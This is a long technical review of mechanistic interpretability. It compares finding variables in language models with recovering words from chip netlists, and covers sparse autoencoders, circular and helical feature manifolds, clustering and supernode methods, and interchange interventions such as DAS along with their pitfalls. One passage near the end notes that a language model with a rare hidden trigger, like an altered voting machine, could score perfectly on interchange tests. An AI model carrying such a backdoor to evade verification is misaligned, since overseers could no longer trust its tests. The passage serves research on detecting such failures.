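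Paulo and Belrose think we should stop expecting a single answer and treat each dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition". Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes for each task. This is sensible for steering a model or finding a particular concept, but less helpful for listing every feature to show that a model never lies, because an incomplete dictionary could miss the one that matters. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two dictionaries suggest different mechanisms, they can't both be correct. I think that is too strict, since the two readings of an internet address are both correct. But we can translate exactly between those readings, and nobody has shown that we can translate exactly between two typical dictionaries.

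Runs may disagree partly because they describe the same larger unit with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues created data from 80 ordinary directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 more that all lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but their latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, even though the runs partly agreed on the plane. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different runs also occupied similar subspaces, but those subspaces had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so we would expect a lot of overlap anyway. The synthetic case is clearer because the data determine the plane much better than they determine any single direction in it.

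## When do several features make up one variable?

The plane that Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders partly agreed on suggests another way to match the two problems. Perhaps a feature corresponds to a single bit, or to one of the values a word can take, and several features together correspond to the word. Interpretability researchers would then have to find the features and work out which ones belong to the same variable. Chip analysts only have to do the grouping, because they can see the wires from the start.

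### A word is a subspace

A subspace is everything we can reach by combining a few directions, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Take a four-bit word and let each of its wires be one axis of a space. The word then occupies a four-dimensional subspace of the space of all the chip's wires, and its sixteen possible contents are the corners of a four-dimensional cube. Its value is

8b_3 + 4b_2 + 2b_1 + b_0,

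which is the reading along the direction (8, 4, 2, 1).

Suppose an analyst knows which number the chip is handling at each moment but not which wires hold it. The analyst can fit a linear probe, here a weighted sum of wires that predicts the number. With enough data, the fitted weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1 for these four wires and about zero for unrelated wires. The analyst can tell from the weights which wires make up the word and how its bits are ordered.

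The probe still misses most of the word. If all sixteen numbers are equally common, the value's direction accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the four wires, and we could remove that direction and still tell all sixteen numbers apart. A probe can also ignore b_0 and still explain 84/85 of the variation in the value (an R² of 0.988), although it can't be used to tell odd numbers from even ones.

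The word's value also depends on whether the chip treats it as a signed number. If it does, 1011 stands for −5 instead of 11, and the value's direction is (−8, 4, 2, 1) instead of (8, 4, 2, 1). The two directions are about 120° apart but lie in the same subspace, and a probe finds whichever one the analyst trains it to find.

Changing the number by moving along the probe's direction doesn't work either. The table shows what happens if we start from 5 and move just far enough for the reading to become 6.

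| State of the wires | b_3 | b_2 | b_1 | b_0 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| The number 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 5, moved along the direction | 0.09 | 1.05 | 0.02 | 1.01 | 6 |

The probe now reads 6, but a gate that treats anything above 0.5 as a 1 still receives 5. To change the number properly, we need to know where 6 lies in the subspace.

### Circles of days and months

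Similar things happen in language models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) lets a feature be a vector with several entries instead of a single strength. It calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, if latitude and longitude are independent, a location is two features. A point on a circle doesn't split this way, because its vertical coordinate must be 0 when its horizontal coordinate is at the maximum, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

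By this definition, many words on a chip would not count as single features. If all sixteen values of a four-bit word are equally likely, its bits are independent and the word splits into four features. The lowest bit of a decimal digit stored in four bits would also be a separate feature, because odd and even digits are equally common whatever the other three bits are. The definition depends on which values occur together, whereas a designer groups bits by what the circuit will do with them. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and doesn't involve interventions.

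They looked for irreducible features by clustering the latents of a sparse autoencoder. In three of the 1,000 clusters from GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in the right order. These three clusters ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a score that combines the two tests for irreducibility.

Despite its circles, GPT-2 correctly completed only 8 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral 7B completed 31 correctly, along with 125 of 144 similar prompts about months. To find out whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles, Engels and colleagues moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of that layer's activation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as copying the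 entire activation from a prompt about the other day.

They also tried positions inside and outside the circle that no real prompt produces. Mistral's answer mostly depended on the angle. This is much better evidence than the shape alone, because no single straight axis through the plane gives the angle.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted each number a with nine quantities: a itself, plus

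cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The resulting shape, a line combined with several circles, is called a generalised helix. The numbers 37 and 47 have the same position on the first three circles and are 36° apart on the fourth. The numbers 37 and 38 are on opposite sides of the first circle but only 3.6° apart on the fourth. Bits are also periodic, with b_0 repeating every 2 numbers, b_1 every 4 and b_2 every 8.

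To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the one the fit gives for the right number. The table shows how much this raised the model's score for the right answer, at the layer where each method worked best. The polynomial uses the powers of a from 1 to 9, and the fourth column uses the nine directions in which the activations vary most.

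| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the value and its powers recover less than half of the effect, so a probe for the value would miss most of what the model uses. The helix recovers 86%, but it does worse than the nine main directions on three of the tasks. This suggests that the helix leaves out part of the model's representation of a number, so if that representation is one variable, nobody has fully described it yet.

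### Counting characters

The character count in a line of text is a particularly clear example because a linear probe seems to work so well. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line already has. After the first layer, a linear probe predicts this count with an R² of 0.985, nearly the same as that of the four-bit probe that ignores b_0.

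The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and 95% of their variation lies in six dimensions. Researchers often call such a curve a feature manifold. Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for another count. Doing this for the last two tokens in three early layers was enough to change where the model broke the line. Removing those six dimensions did much more harm when the next token was a line break than when it wasn't.

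Ten latents also describe the curve. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and most counts activate two of them. Like the curve detectors in InceptionV1, they resemble the outputs of a decoder more than the bits of a number. The six coordinates of the subspace are closer to bits, because each gives partial information about every count.

The latents were still useful. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried probes without them and made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* finds latents with similar hill-shaped responses in other models. It also reports that automatic descriptions of single latents often miss the latents' role in counting, perhaps because that role only makes sense when the whole family is considered together.

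It isn't clear how much of the model's behaviour the curve explains. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), models trained to follow an idealised helix had a line-breaking error of 7.3 characters. The error was 7.9 for models trained on the count through a probe, but 4.6 for models trained on line breaking itself.

### Finding the groups

In all three studies, the researchers already knew which quantity to look for or could recognise it when they saw it. To find unfamiliar variables, researchers need a cue that shows which features belong together. The netlist counterparts in this table are only approximate.

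| Method | Cue | Closest counterpart in netlists |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering by direction | Latents point in similar directions | Elements sit close together on the chip |
| Clustering by co-activation | Latents are active together or exclude each other | In some controllers, exactly one flip-flop per state is on |
| Subspace decomposition | Parts of the activation space vary independently | None |
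| Supernodes made from descriptions | Features seem to mean the same thing | Surviving wire names |
| Supernodes made from test prompts | Features respond alike to chosen inputs | Simulation with chosen inputs |
| Supernodes made from attributions | Neurons have similar causes and effects | Fan-in and fan-out |

The simplest version of the method Engels and colleagues used to cluster latents links two of them if the cosine similarity of their directions is above a threshold, and treats every connected set as a cluster. Suppose seven latents are evenly spaced around a circle, one for each day of the week. Neighbours have a similarity of 0.62, so a threshold of 0.5 links all seven in a ring, even though the latents for Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.90. With only three evenly spaced latents, each pair has a similarity of −0.5, so the method links none of them. Engels and colleagues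 argue that the sparsity penalty makes an autoencoder more likely to use many latents for a circle, which should help. The method would not link the bits of a word, because their axes are perpendicular.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that grouping latents by similar direction often fails in practice. They describe two ways an autoencoder can represent a curve: with a few latents that are all active along the whole curve, like axes, or with many latents that each cover a short stretch. In either case, latents that belong together may point in quite different directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the autoencoders mixed the two solutions and needed many more latents than the curves have dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also helps explain why separate training runs disagree, because different sets of latents can cover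 the same curve equally well.

They instead looked at which latents are active at the same time. Let s_i be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. They fitted the model

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij · s_i · s_j + Σ h_i · s_i),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number h_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall. J_ij measures the direct link between two latents after the model has accounted for all the others. Latents that act as axes for the same curve have positive links because they're active together. Latents that cover different stretches have negative links, since a day can't be both Monday and Thursday. The program treats strong links of either sign as evidence that two latents belong together.

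Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures, including these links, on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The links and a simpler measure of co-activation separated the three groups best, while similarity of direction did not recover them. Nine latents is a very small test, but the method also found known groups without labels, and a new group for uncertainty in scientific writing. The researchers still call this kind of grouping unreliable because some latents respond to several unrelated things, which blurs the links.

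The method would reveal little about ordinary words on a chip, because their bits can be independent. It would work better on a controller with one flip-flop per state, since switching one flip-flop on means switching the others off.

### Splitting the whole space

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the activation space directly, without using latents. They treat a variable as a group of mutually exclusive features, such as the possible identities of the previous token. Features from different groups can occur in any combination. In a toy network with 40 features in two such groups, training placed the groups in perpendicular subspaces, although the directions of features within each group overlapped.

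Their program learns a rotation of the activation space and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks. It chooses the rotation that brings each point closest to its nearest neighbour within each block. To see why this works, suppose a block contains one variable with three features, so that every point lies on one of three lines. If 1,000 points are spread along three lines of length 1, the nearest neighbour on the same line is about 0.0015 away on average. If the block mixes two variables and the points fill a square with sides of length 1, the average distance is about 0.016. The program also merges blocks that still share a lot of information.

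Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2, using five pieces of information whose role was known from earlier research, such as the previous token and the last two digits of a year. They replaced one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. On their scale, 0 means an even spread, values near 1 mean that one subspace has nearly all the effect, and anything above 0.6 is satisfactory. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clustered latents and 0.21 for random subspaces. They chose the method's settings using the same tests, which probably raised its score a little. Clustered latents did better on some individual measures.

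Many of the subspaces have a consistent meaning. Separate subspaces hold the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. This is the closest match to a list of registers, because each subspace keeps its role while its contents change between inputs. But the program starts with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so it would miss small variables or combine them with others. It also requires the subspaces to be perpendicular. Like DANA, it assigns each part of the space to only one group, and that may not be possible in a network that stores variables in superposition.

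### Supernodes

An attribution graph shows which features affected the model's output on a particular prompt, and how they affected each other. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, introduced these graphs for a model with some of its layers replaced by a more interpretable substitute. Even a short prompt can involve thousands of features, so researchers group those that seem to play the same role into "supernodes". They originally did this by hand, based on the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes.

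A language model can take over much of this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model reads descriptions of the features and sorts them into groups. It is told to separate features for a concept from features that make the model under study say it. On 100 prompts asking for the capital of the state containing a given city, the pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate step, the state, in 97. This shows that the descriptions contain the right information, but the grouping can be no better than the descriptions.

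*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead groups features by their responses to a few test prompts. It compares these groups with random ones because the field has no standard clustering method. Its tests cover only factual questions with one intermediate step.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use a cue that chip analysts would recognise. For each neuron and prompt, their tool estimates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next word. It compares two neurons on each list, giving similarities p and q, sets any negative similarity to zero, and combines them as

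2pq / (p + q).

If the neurons have similar causes (p = 0.9) but mostly different effects (q = 0.1), they score 0.18, whereas a simple average would give 0.5. If their effects are opposite, they score 0. The tool averages the scores over the prompts in which both neurons matter and then forms clusters. DANA also compares predecessors and successors, but it can merge two groups of flip-flops when only their predecessors or only their successors agree.

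On the question about Dallas, most clusters had little effect when Arora and colleagues switched them off. The effects of the others mostly matched their labels. Switching off the cluster for the first token of a capital's name changed the model's top answer from "Austin" to "Texas". Switching off the "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. The 64 clusters weren't sharply separated, though. They scored only 0.19 on a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1. Arora and colleagues also had to choose the number of clusters themselves.

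A "Texas" supernode represents the value of a variable, the state, on this prompt, rather than the variable itself. It is like a note that a register currently holds 13, without a record of where the register is. To find the variable, a researcher would have to match the "Texas" supernode with those for California and Georgia in other prompts, and check that the model uses them in the same way. Huang and Hahn make the related argument that subspaces can describe a circuit for all inputs at once, while a graph of features applies to only one input.

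### When a curve is not one variable

Activations can form a curve even if the network never uses the curve's coordinates together. Suppose a network has one direction for temperature and a perpendicular one for the length of the day, and its later layers use them separately. In text about a single city, the warmest weeks come after the longest days, so the activations trace a loop over the year. Engels and colleagues' definition would count the loop as a single two-dimensional feature, because the two coordinates depend on each other. But the dependence comes from the weather, and the network still has two variables.

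*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives a simpler geometric example. Its points lie on a twisted surface, but their class depends only on their position along one straight axis. A later layer could ignore the twist and separate the two classes using only that position.

Some published examples may also look tidier than most. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) states that its main pictures took about an hour to select. It also shows the first four subspaces without any selection, and one of them contains two separate concepts, with words such as "global" on one side and words such as "believe" on the other. Gurnee and colleagues warn that even a real variable may share its subspace with other features in superposition, although they think this is less likely for the character count, which is active almost all the time.

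Moving activations along a curve often changes the model's behaviour smoothly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a close match between the activations and the behaviour, even in tasks the model learns from its prompt, where it argues that patterns in the training data can't fully explain the match. This is good evidence that positions on the curve matter to the model, but it doesn't show that the curve is one variable. Moving along the temperature loop would also change the output smoothly, since it would change both variables a little at a time.

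The bits of a word form a number because something, such as an adder, uses them together, even though we can flip one bit without flipping the others. So being able to alter the temperature without altering the length of the day doesn't settle whether they are separate variables either. We need to look for an operation in the network that uses the whole subspace.

The character count passes this test better than most proposed variables. To decide when a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the count with the line's width, which it represents on a similar curve. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads (the parts of a transformer that combine information from different tokens) that rotate one curve to line up with the other at a particular offset. The match is strongest when the difference between the two numbers is in a certain range, and several heads with different offsets together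 estimate how many characters remain. This matching wouldn't work if the counts lay along a single straight line, because a reading along it would rise or fall steadily with the count instead of being highest at one particular count. A chip would probably make the comparison by subtracting one word from the other, using every bit of both.

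## How can a proposed neural variable be traced and tested?

To propagate a word, Subramanyan and colleagues first guess which wires carry it next, then show, using symbols in place of numbers, that every value reaches those wires. Interpretability researchers can similarly guess where a feature goes by comparing directions and weights in different layers, then test the guess by swapping activations between two inputs.

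### Following a feature through the layers

Tracing a variable through a transformer mostly means following the residual stream, a running total for each token. Each attention layer and MLP layer (a layer of neurons that processes each token separately) reads this total and adds its output to it. According to *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), earlier work found that most features in the stream change relatively little from layer to layer. A researcher can therefore train a sparse autoencoder on each of two layers and pair latents that have similar directions.

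*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists two ways to pair latents across layers. One pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other layer, so several latents can share a partner. The other looks for the best one-to-one pairing, which assigns a latent a partner even if its feature exists in only one of the layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matches latents without running the network on any data, and finds that matching gets harder when more than 100 latents are active at once. Crosscoders avoid matching by learning one set of latents shared across several layers.

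Matching latents between layers does not show that the earlier latent causes the later one, since a layer might erase a feature and write a similar one. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matches latents between training runs, but its advice also applies to layers. It recommends separate counts of the pairs with similar directions and the pairs that pass a test of their effect on the output.

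Transcoders follow a feature through the computation of an MLP layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the layer's output from that same output, whereas a transcoder predicts it from the layer's input. Each latent reads along a direction e in the input and writes along a direction d in the output. If latent i has the value z_i, its direct contribution to latent j in a later layer, before the later latent's offset and ReLU, is

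z_i · (e_j · d_i).

The extra ability seems to come with little loss of accuracy. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders at six places in an image generator. With the same number of active latents, the transcoders did about as well or slightly better.

A transcoder's prediction isn't exact, so the layer's true output is the prediction plus an error. We have no description of the error, so we can't trace any influence that passes through it. If a tenth of a variable's remaining influence were lost this way at each of five layers, we could trace only 59% of it through all five.

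Attention causes a different problem, because the weight a head gives each token depends on what the tokens contain. If we fix these weights at their values for one prompt, we can trace what the head copied, but not why it copied from one token rather than another. The weights act somewhat like the select signal of a multiplexer, but word propagation tries both values of a select signal, whereas this trace uses only the weights from one prompt.

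### Swapping part of a computation

An interchange intervention tests a guess about where a network stores a variable. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. We hypothesize that it first computes t = a + b, stores t in some part S of its activations, and then adds c. We run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 5, 9). We then run the base input again, but replace S with its contents from the source run, and let the network finish.

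| What S holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| a alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The complete sum | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. It doesn't show that the network has already added a and b, because S might store them separately, and the swap would still give 12. We can check for this by looking for a smaller part of S whose swap gives 9. We would also repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps that produce the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

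The three-number adder that stores only p and q, where p + 2q is the total, would fail this test. It stores the same p and q for the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so nothing copied from p and q can show whether a + b was 1 or 0.

### Learning what to swap

In a network, S may not be a group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a two-neuron network that computes the AND of two bits:

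h_1 = 0.94x_1 − 0.34x_2

h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2

The network answers "true" if h_1 + h_2 is above 1.8. If we copy h_1 from the source input (1, 1) into the base input (0, 1), the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer stays false. It would have become true if h_1 held the first bit. The two activations are the input bits rotated by 20°. If we rotate them back, copy the first coordinate from the source and restore the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is true.

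Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns such a rotation for larger networks. The user chooses a layer, a hypothesis and the number of dimensions to swap. If h is the base activation vector, h_s is the source's and P is the projection onto the chosen subspace, the swap produces

h' = h + P(h_s − h).

DAS compares the network's output with the output the hypothesis predicts and adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference, while keeping the network's weights fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions to swap.

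*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls this strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher proposes an algorithm first and then searches for its variables. The solver that Subramanyan and colleagues used on the oc8051's arithmetic unit also needed a reference operation, but an earlier step supplied its input word, whereas DAS has to find the variable as well.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They tested three hypotheses about what the network computes before reaching its answer. The table gives the accuracy for a version with 16 neurons per layer, when DAS could swap the most dimensions. Chance is about 0.50.

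| Proposed variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The first row is good evidence that layer 1 computes both comparisons. A search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60 there, so an analyst who grouped neurons the way DANA groups flip-flops would probably have missed the variables. The figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to train the rotation.

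The group also checked for the side-by-side problem. In this network, they could not split the "first pair matches" subspace into parts that hold the objects' identities. They also trained a version of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, and found a subspace in it that seemed to record whether one word implies another ("dog" implies "mammal"). That subspace had 100% accuracy, but a second rotation split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words.

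### Tracing one variable through GPT-2

DAS can also show where a variable first appears. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) traces one through GPT-2 as the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that this information determines which name later heads copy.

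The table shows how well swapping one direction transferred this name-position variable at the last token. Layer numbering starts at 0, and a swap with no effect scores 0%.

| Place | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| Residual stream before layer 8 | 11% |
| Output of layer 8's attention | 48% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 69% |
| Neurons of layer 8's MLP | 4% |

Most of the variable therefore seems to enter the stream through layer 8's attention. No single head there carried it. The most important head scored 0% alone, and the two most important heads together scored under 20%.

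The later heads use the variable to set their attention weights. A trace that held those weights fixed would show "Mary" moving to the end of the sentence but omit the variable that determined the answer.

### Does a successful swap find the right subspace?

A swap can produce the predicted output without changing the path the network normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h_2 + h_3. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is dormant (it could affect the output but is always 0), and the third carries x to the output.

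| Hidden units | h_1 | h_2 | h_3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| After swapping h_3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| After swapping along (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the source differs from the base along the chosen direction only because h_1 differs. But the direction also includes h_2, so the swap gives h_2 a value it never normally has. The output changes as if we had swapped h_3, even though h_3 hasn't changed.

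Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in MLP layers. Each of GPT-2's MLP layers has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect. They tested this on name position by comparing a direction DAS found among layer 8's neurons with one it found in the residual stream. For each direction, they removed the part that should have no effect and repeated the test. They also swapped the whole component.

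The second column below shows how far each swap moved the model's preference between the two names. At 0% the preference doesn't change, and above 100% the model on average prefers the other name.

| What they swapped | Shift in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, ineffective part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0% |
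| Stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Stream direction, part unread by the name-copying heads removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The stream direction keeps nearly all its effect, while the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that the swap might disturb one of them. They consider this unlikely, partly because they could find an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. This is their best evidence, since random weights contain nothing learned about names.

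Wu and colleagues reject the term "illusion" and read 4.2% as a failure to find a variable at all. They also point out that the shift in preference can be about 50% when the probability of a name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025, which leaves the answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component with a shift of this size still matters, because three of them together could change the answer.

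The reply's main technical point is that h_3 fails the same test. The output depends only on the activations along (0, 2, 1), and the part of h_3's direction along this line is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with that shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, but rescaling the vector to length 1 gives 5. The supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it, so h_3 does no better in either version of the test. The toy network is poorly suited to settling the dispute because only one direction affects its output.

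The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 itself. Both find that the name-position variable is in the residual stream after layer 8, and that swapping all or part of the MLP rarely changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS on the residual stream, because everything an earlier layer passes on at that token has to go through it. They also recommend checking DAS results in other ways.

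They also reported directions that made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, complete one fact with the answer to another, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction came from a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model give the source fact's answer, which would be little evidence of how the model recalls facts.

### When the map can be anything

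The choice of a rotation is itself an assumption. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with any learnable, invertible function in its place. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on this function, a network can be matched to any algorithm for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

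- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations exist that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
- The network solves the task.

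The sum of three numbers shows why the result holds. Suppose a network adds all three in one step and never computes a + b. By the second assumption, its activations identify a, b and c. A flexible enough map can look up these numbers, add a and b itself, and put the result in its first coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map only has to return activations that lead to the output 12, which exist by the third assumption. The test succeeds because the map has done the addition. The second assumption matters because no map can recover a + b from the adder that stores only p and q.

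Sutter and colleagues also found that such maps can be learned in practice. In the network that compares pairs, a flexible map scored almost perfectly in all three layers, including the third, where rotations did badly. It scored over 80% on a network with random weights. On the name task, it reached 100% for Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem's fifth assumption excludes these cases, so they are separate evidence that a high score can come from the map.

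A high score is stronger evidence when the map is restricted. A netlist method that looks for an 8-bit word among 16 wires has 12,870 possible groups. If each wrong group had an independent 50% chance of passing any one test, the chance that any wrong group would pass 100 tests is about 1 in 10^26. A rotation of 16 activations has 120 adjustable numbers and a rotation of 768 has 294,528, so the larger rotation can fit far more by chance. Even rotations can be too flexible. When Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on random networks, its accuracy was no better than chance on small ones but rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the input.

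Testing on new kinds of input gives some protection. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map failed when they used different names for training and testing, but Makelov and colleagues' stream direction worked with names and sentence patterns it hadn't been trained on.

A map can also be too restricted. Maps limited to groups of neurons missed the comparisons that a rotation found perfectly. On a chip, limiting the map to wires is safe because each gate takes its inputs from individual wires. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is a reason to prefer rotations. But rotations may also be too restrictive, because a network could store a variable in a curved form and unpack it over several layers. Sutter and colleagues know of no general rule for how much flexibility to allow and advise deciding case by case.

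### Samples and proofs

Geiger and colleagues' formal definition requires an algorithm and a network to agree for every input and every intervention. In practice, researchers measure accuracy on a sample. If 1,000 random swaps all succeed, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of similar swaps would fail. This bound does not cover other kinds of input. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even 100% accuracy applies only to the interventions performed.

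The main risk is that tests miss rare exceptions. A 32-bit word could reach the next register correctly except when it holds one particular value. A thousand random tests would have about a 1 in 4 million chance of including that value, whereas a symbolic proof covers all four billion. The altered voting machine would also pass most random tests, since few would contain its secret key sequence. A language model with a similarly rare trigger could score perfectly on an interchange test.

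For small networks, researchers can test every pair of base and source inputs. The AND network has only 16 pairs. Modular addition with P = 113 has 12,769 inputs and about 163 million pairs, which a computer can still check. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible prompts of just ten tokens, so a proof covering all of them would need a method that doesn't check them one at a time.
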